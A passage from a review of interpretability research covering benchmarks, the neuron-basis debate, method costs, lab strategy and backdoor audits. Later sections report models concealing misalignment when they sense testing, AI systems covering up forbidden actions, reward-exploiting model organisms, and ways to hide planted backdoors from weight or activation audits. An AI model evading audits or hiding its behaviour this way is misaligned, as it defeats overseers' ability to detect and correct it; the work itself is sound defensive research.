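Arora and colleagues compared units on one family of tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, covers a wider range. One half of it scores methods for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs. The score is how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on its five tasks for Llama 3.1. RelP and edge attribution patching tied at an average of 0.08, while EAP-IG averaged 0.10 and random choice 0.74. Arora and colleagues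 nevertheless describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark. RelP adds little over edge attribution patching when the units are this large, whatever it adds for single neurons.

The other half of MIB tests methods for finding where a model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method, did best, and that SAE features did no better than "neurons", by which they mean the ordinary coordinates of a hidden vector. This is a poor result for SAEs, because the residual stream has no privileged basis and so its coordinates have no special status, but it isn't evidence about the neurons inside an MLP.

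DAS, from Geiger and colleagues (2024), starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model first works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb. DAS looks for a direction u that holds this variable. The researcher runs two sentences, a base and a source, and replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along u:

h′ = h_base + (u · h_source − u · h_base)u.

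If the source is plural, the base sentence should now get a plural verb. With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts u until swaps like this give the outputs the algorithm predicts. For variables that need more than one dimension, DAS learns a rotation of the whole space and swaps several of the rotated coordinates.

A two-dimensional example shows the advantage over single coordinates. Let u = (0.6, 0.8), with plural subjects at (3, 4) and singular ones at (−3, −4). Copying only the first coordinate of a plural activation into a singular one gives (3, −4), whose value along u is −1.4, still on the singular side. Swapping along u gives exactly (3, 4). DAS also has an advantage over an SAE because its training optimises the swaps that the benchmark scores, while an SAE learns its directions from reconstruction, before anyone has specified the variable. The success of DAS is consistent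 with the steering results, where training helped most when it targeted the task.

But training a direction to make the swap succeed can produce one that the model doesn't use to store the feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate tracks the subject's number but no later layer uses it, while the second would change the verb but is always zero. A singular activation is (−1, 0) and a plural one is (1, 0). With u = (0.71, 0.71), the swap turns the singular activation into roughly (0, 1). The verb changes because the second coordinate is now 1, although the model never stores number there. Gradient descent will find such a direction if swapping along it changes the verb.

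More flexible maps make the problem worse. Some researchers have questioned limiting the map to a rotation, since a model might store a variable along a curve. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm can be matched to any network under fairly mild assumptions. Intuitively, if every prompt produces a different activation, a powerful enough map can recover the prompt, carry out the proposed algorithm itself, and return an activation that leads to the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the map performed. In the paper's experiments, such maps achieved perfect scores on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

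Standard DAS avoids the extreme case because a rotation can't carry out much of an algorithm. Restricting DAS to rotations is justified only if the model stores its variables along straight directions, and the circular arrangement of weekdays in Llama shows that models don't always do this. A DAS result is therefore much more convincing when reported with the score of the same procedure on a random network.

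### The claim that neurons are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that makes a far broader claim than Arora and colleagues had. Cammarata argues that researchers can study most neurons directly, and that the field misread some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, which Cammarata had helped to establish. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

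Cammarata ran preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The resulting estimates are that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots; about 7% have two related jobs; and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata acknowledges that what counts as one job is a matter of judgement. The share depends on the layer, on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on whether related idioms in two languages count as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The tool used to judge the neurons could also make mistakes. It considered only the preceding text, so it marked some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations as unrelated when "boat" was about to come next. In smaller sets that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of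 cases were not arbitrary mixtures, a weaker condition than having one main job. Cammarata would rather not have given a single score, but included one because early readers felt lost without it.

Older studies found almost the reverse. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues examined a one-layer model and gave its median neuron 0 out of 14 on their rubric, because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project started by Cammarata found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Since then, the models and the standard for interpretability have changed and the tools have improved, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not show that neurons themselves have become more interpretable.

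Cammarata's idea of "recursive generalization" shows how much the label "polysemantic" depends on the standard used. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, while someone who watched it develop would see one thing branching out. The explanation is plausible, but a judge who accepts chains of association can connect many things, so it would help to know how often the same judge finds one main job in a random direction.

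*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that researchers use at least five tests for whether a unit has a single meaning. They may ask whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists being split into smaller parts. The same unit can pass one test and fail another. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) separates one neuron's activations into contextual causation and prepositional usage and explains each separately. A different researcher might have looked for one rule covering both.

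### Tests of the claim

In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues followed the essay with a more technical study. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits those activations take part in, and found that most neurons have either a single group or one that matters far more than the rest.

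AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to distinguish from the passages that activate a neuron with a recognisable topic. In a harder test, the researchers used the descriptions to simulate each neuron's strong activations token by token and put the simulated values back into the model. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

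Both results are strongest where the neuron is most active. Tigges and colleagues consider this part of the finding because strong activations also affect the model most. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that had a rare second use for tornadoes.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong by inneratom-ai (2026), challenged the sparsity figure, which comes from a single model. It applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary dense models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as model size increased, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number needed rose, because larger models have so many more neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. The 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement are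 a much smaller set, covering only the part of the model that settles one grammatical choice.

The reply also suggests that the neurons' apparent selectivity comes partly from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the router had already grouped similar tokens together. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the Goodfire model, where routing depends much less on the token, so the explanation may not apply there. The Goodfire figure also left out an expert that is always active, and including it raises the share of active neurons the model kept from 7.8% to about 18%. None of this tests the 90% figure, because a network can use few neurons at a time even if nobody understands them. To test that figure, inneratom-ai has promised a separate labelling study.

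Other critics doubted that the essay changes much. According to newsroomamerica.com (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because naming the main job of most parts does not explain how the parts work together.

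testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but recalls that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. That makes the choice of text important. A description based on ordinary text could be accurate nearly all the time and still miss something like the tornado use, and a rare use may be the one that matters for safety.

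Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, provide independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons do to the output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one Llama neuron promotes "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, which have little in common, but not if judged by its output, which is the same word each time. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact.

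In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods.

### What this leaves of superposition

Cammarata's case against superposition rests mainly on InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. The first studies found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron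 for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts. If a lack of room caused such mixing, the smallest versions should have shown the most of it.

This seriously challenges superposition as the explanation for that model's messy neurons, but it doesn't show that superposition is false in general. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored five variables in two dimensions, so networks can learn superposition. Where large networks use it is still an open question.

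Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons are that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the need to save space is much greater in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total, write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If even a tenth of those neurons each wrote a separate concept, the stream would have to hold about eleven concepts per dimension. So even if the neurons were perfectly readable, there could still be heavy superposition in the residual stream, and the argument for training a dictionary there would remain largely intact.

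## What the methods cost and what laboratories have chosen

Even if the residual stream holds enough superposition to justify a dictionary, training one can take a lot of compute and storage. According to Liu and Han, Gemma Scope (2024), Google's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, required training hundreds of SAEs with tens of millions of features in total, storing about 20 PiB of activations (over 20,000 terabytes), and using more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3.

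### What a dictionary costs

Larger dictionaries need more text. For Gemma 2 2B, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists 4 billion training tokens for an SAE with 16,000 features, 8 billion for sizes from 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion for a million features.

ICA needs far less data. Liu and Han fitted it to one million activations per layer, while the smallest of these SAEs was trained on 4 billion. At four bytes per number, a million activations from Gemma 2 2B take up about 9 gigabytes, and 4 billion take up 37 terabytes. However, FastICA goes through its whole sample at every iteration. The full procedure took 2,741 iterations for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, compared with 3,492 for standard fitting. ICA also returns fewer components. On Gemma 2 2B the limit is 2,304 per layer, about a seventh of the size of the smallest SAE's dictionary.

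Few projects are as large as Gemma Scope, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) itemises the computing used for a smaller one. Training a transcoder for one layer usually took about three hours on a single H200, a data-centre GPU. The runs and sweeps over settings for one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 GPU-hours, enough to train 100 such transcoders. Five transcoders covering all layers took another 140 GPU-hours, and sweeps for JumpReLU versions took 225 to 350. Evaluation took roughly 230 more, plus several thousand CPU-hours to fit probes and at least 50,000 calls to Claude as a judge.

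Training an SAE with the researchers' settings would take much less compute than finding those settings did. The copied settings might not suit another model, though, and the wrong dictionary size or sparsity can change which features the SAE learns. Checking agreement between seeds takes one more three-hour run, about 1% of the time the researchers spent on that layer, so at this scale compute is a poor reason for not reporting that agreement.

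### What training-free methods cost

Circuit methods that use only the fixed model need no training, but researchers must repeat the computation for every behaviour they study. If exact patching takes two forward passes for each connection and prompt pair, then testing 10,000 connections on 100 pairs takes two million passes, and testing all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small takes about 6.5 million. Attribution patching and RelP need only 300 passes for the same 100 pairs, two forward and one backward per pair. Integrated gradients with ten backward passes needs several times more computation than these two methods, but still far less than exact patching.

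The bootstrap test for circuits need not take much more computation. Edge attribution patching averages its scores over prompts, so a researcher who saves the scores for each prompt can resample the prompts 100 times without running the model again. Further runs are needed only to test how well each new circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

Fitting the Jacobian lens (J-lens) takes little text but a lot of compute. For each prompt, Petrowitsch and colleagues count one forward pass and d backward passes, where d is the number of coordinates in an activation. With d = 4,096 and the 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used, that makes about 4.1 million backward passes, covering roughly 520 million token positions. This is about an eighth of the 4 billion positions used to train a small Gemma Scope SAE. However, the J-lens covers every layer at once, and ten prompts were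 enough to fit a usable one. Once fitted, it needs only one more matrix multiplication per reading than the logit lens.

### When someone else has paid

Users can avoid the cost of training an SAE if somebody has already released one for the right model, layer and site. Besides Gemma Scope, there are public collections for Llama and Qwen models, and Google has released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models. Researchers also publish fitted J-lenses, and Liu and Han released their ICA fits.

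Running a released SAE can still take a lot of compute, however. For Gemma 2 2B, the encoder of an SAE with 16,384 features has about 38 million weights, or 1.5% as many as the language model. With a million features, the encoder has about 2.4 billion, nearly as many as the language model.

Public dictionaries are also not available for every model. In October 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reported no known public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B, two of the most studied open models. Liu and Han point out that new open models are released faster than SAEs for them. A researcher who wants to study a newly released model will probably have to train a dictionary or use another method.

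Users of a released SAE also inherit someone else's settings. The 2025 comparison used the "canonical" SAEs from Gemma Scope, which have about 100 active features. There was no canonical set of transcoders, so the researchers chose them by hand. Their average number of active features in the first 11 layers ranged from about 70 to 115. Widespread use of one release can also make seed sensitivity harder to notice. If 20 teams use the same dictionary, they will find the same features, but only because the features came from a single training run.

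### Running the model on a reconstruction

An SAE that only reads activations doesn't affect the model's output. Its reconstruction error matters when the rest of the model has to run on the reconstruction. The measure on which Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model),

where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE its loss on reconstructed activations, and L_zero its loss when those activations are set to zero. If the three are 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. But perplexity, the exponential of the loss, still rises by a factor of e^0.2, or 22%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so this is a noticeable decline.

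*Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper that accompanied the release, found that transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP's output did when both had the same number of active features. It suggests that transcoders may scale less well to larger models or to gated MLPs, that JumpReLU may help SAEs more, or that there may be implementation errors in its own transcoders or in the SAEs of Dunefsky and colleagues. The result is a problem because a transcoder's main purpose is to stand in for the MLP. Researchers can add the missing error back, as Ameisen and colleagues do, but part of the computation then stays unexplained.

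### Models made sparse from the start

Another option is to build sparsity into the language model, so that there is nothing to reconstruct. Takahashi and colleagues did this in their TopK language models by keeping only the 64 largest values of the hidden state in every layer except the last two. They phased the restriction in over the first fifth of training with

y = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(x)·m,

where f is an ordinary activation function, m is 1 for the 64 largest values and 0 for the rest, and α falls from 1 to 0. The model's own coordinates then take the place of SAE features. One coordinate, for example, represented work in every layer, and amplifying it made the model write about work.

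The resulting language model is weaker. The table compares models of two widths, all trained on the same 20 billion tokens. The last three columns give accuracy in percent. Random guessing scores about 25 on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the right ending), and 50 on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

| Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
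|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, ordinary, 8 layers | 14.67 | 50.0 | 28.8 | 50.7 |
| Width 1,024, ordinary, 24 layers | 11.76 | 56.3 | 32.1 | 48.9 |
| Width 1,024, TopK, 24 layers | 14.96 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 49.6 |
| Width 2,048, ordinary, 8 layers | 11.22 | 58.1 | 32.8 | 51.1 |
| Width 2,048, ordinary, 24 layers | 9.33 | 64.1 | 37.5 | 53.2 |
| Width 2,048, TopK, 24 layers | 11.63 | 32.6 | 27.9 | 52.3 |

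Takahashi and colleagues describe the task results as "largely on par" with those of the ordinary models. That is hard to accept for ARC-Easy, where the TopK models score 26 and 31 points lower, not far above chance. The WinoGrande scores are close, but even the ordinary models barely beat chance on that task. The narrower TopK model did slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage (33.3% compared with 31.6%), although the wider one did worse. At both widths, the 24-layer TopK model has a higher perplexity than an ordinary model with 8 layers.

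It is also unclear how much this improves interpretability. The TopK models' neurons respond to a narrower range of tokens, which Takahashi and colleagues take as a sign of specialisation, but Heap and colleagues found narrow features in random transformers too. The TopK models have no separate dictionary whose seed could matter, but retraining the language model with another seed might still assign concepts to different coordinates.

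### Changes of strategy at DeepMind and Anthropic

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues. The team would work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on tasks with a clear outcome, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

SAEs are the post's main example of what had gone wrong. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Nanda and colleagues now think this was a mistake, because nobody knew how reducing the error without eliminating it affected what an SAE could do. They learned more from practical tests, including the disappointing one with harmful requests, although they still find SAEs useful for discovering things they weren't looking for.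 They advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and designing something more complicated only when those fail.

One reported success with steering vectors comes from Anthropic. Tests for misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly found none, because the model was good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

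The post doesn't claim that more ambitious work is useless, and some readers thought it conceded too much. One commenter objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity and nobody could have planned them around a practical goal. Another replied that most progress is incremental.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that its interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions,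 and investigators need to find out why.

Neither company has switched entirely from trained methods to training-free ones. Anthropic's J-lens needs no auxiliary training, but in May 2026 its researchers introduced a method that needs far more than an SAE does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of the language model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented early work on a new kind of SAE. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability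 Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was especially interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

DeepMind's team had the staff and compute to make SAEs work, so its decision to give them a lower priority suggests that they were less useful than it had hoped. The decision is much weaker evidence about reproducibility, because a laboratory may drop a stable method that doesn't help with the question being studied, or keep an unstable one because investigators can check each lead in another way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, and those checks are better evidence for the findings than Anthropic's use of the method. Published audits are also likely to favour cases where a method found something, so they can't show how often it finds nothing or misleads investigators.

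### Looking for backdoors with lenses

Tests with planted behaviours can measure failures as well as successes. Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on two models that had been deliberately given misaligned behaviours. In the model that exploited flaws in its reward system, the lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias". In the model inclined to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". But the researchers read the activations on prompts that brought out the behaviour, and a real auditor may not have such prompts.

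The hidden behaviours that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained into Qwen3.5-4B test this harder case. They were five backdoors, which appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. One model, for example, brought up whales whenever it saw a certain string. The researchers trained one of the backdoors in two ways, and trained a second version of every model to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger, which made 12 settings. The auditor has the original model for comparison but doesn't know the trigger. They compared three sources of evidence:

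- Weights: subtract the original weights from the new ones in the matrices that write to the residual stream, and find the main directions of change.
- Activations: average the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of ordinary text.
- Outputs: count which words the new model makes more likely on ordinary text.

A lens turns the directions from the weights or activations into words. For the whale backdoor, the table shows the highest rank that any whale-related word reached among 72,558 words.

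| Evidence and lens | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activations, J-lens | 22 | 616 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method until the attacker used training to remove the traces. Combining the weights with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the learned weights in this lens mostly discard groups of activations that give poor readouts.

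The weight comparison can also miss backdoors. An attacker can shuffle the neurons in an MLP along with the weights that connect to them, which hides the backdoor by changing almost every weight without changing the model's behavior. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream also hides it. The activation and output comparisons could still find these backdoors, but no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

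For the backdoor that switched off refusals, several methods found words such as "illegal" and "harmful". But for one of the two ways of training the backdoor, those words ranked just as high in a control model that was trained on the same prompts but always refused. The methods had detected that training changed how the model refuses, not that a trigger could switch refusal off. Computing the rankings also requires knowing the target word in advance, so they can be used to compare methods but not to detect an unknown backdoor.

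### The model organism lottery

Researchers call such deliberately altered models "model organisms", and how they make them can determine whether an interpretability method appears to work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes 61 of these models, made from two small language models using seven training methods. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

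They left SAEs out of their main results. Pre-trained SAEs were available for only one of the two base models, so they could test SAEs on only 12 altered models. For each model, they counted how many of the SAE features whose activity had increased most had descriptions related to the model's quirk. To estimate how many would seem related by chance, they also scored each model for a quirk it did not have. Only one of the 12 models exceeded this estimate, scoring 0.062 against 0.057.

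This result counts against SAEs as a way of finding an unknown quirk, but the test was narrow. It used one layer, one dictionary of 16,384 features and published feature descriptions, and the noise floor came from only seven control scores. When the prompts were about military topics, all five submarine models exceeded the noise floor, but an auditor would have to know the topic already to choose such prompts. The logit lens often fell below its noise floor too.

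The other methods gave very different results depending on how the researchers had trained the quirk. At the last layer, where the logit lens and J-lens are identical, submarine-related words had a total probability of 0.034 in one model and 0.687 in another, even though both models had the same quirk and mentioned submarines about equally often. The lower figure came from the more realistic training method, which mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training instead of adding it afterwards.

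The accuracy of trained methods also depended on how a model had learned its quirk. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its accuracy averaged 41.1% for models trained directly on a quirk and 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of another altered model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only for the cake quirk, which most methods had trouble finding.

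Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each method on models made in many different ways. Their results may also limit how far we can generalise from the whale experiment. Petrowitsch and colleagues added all their backdoors to one finished model by fine-tuning it on example answers, so the J++-lens might do less well on a behaviour that a model acquired earlier in its training.
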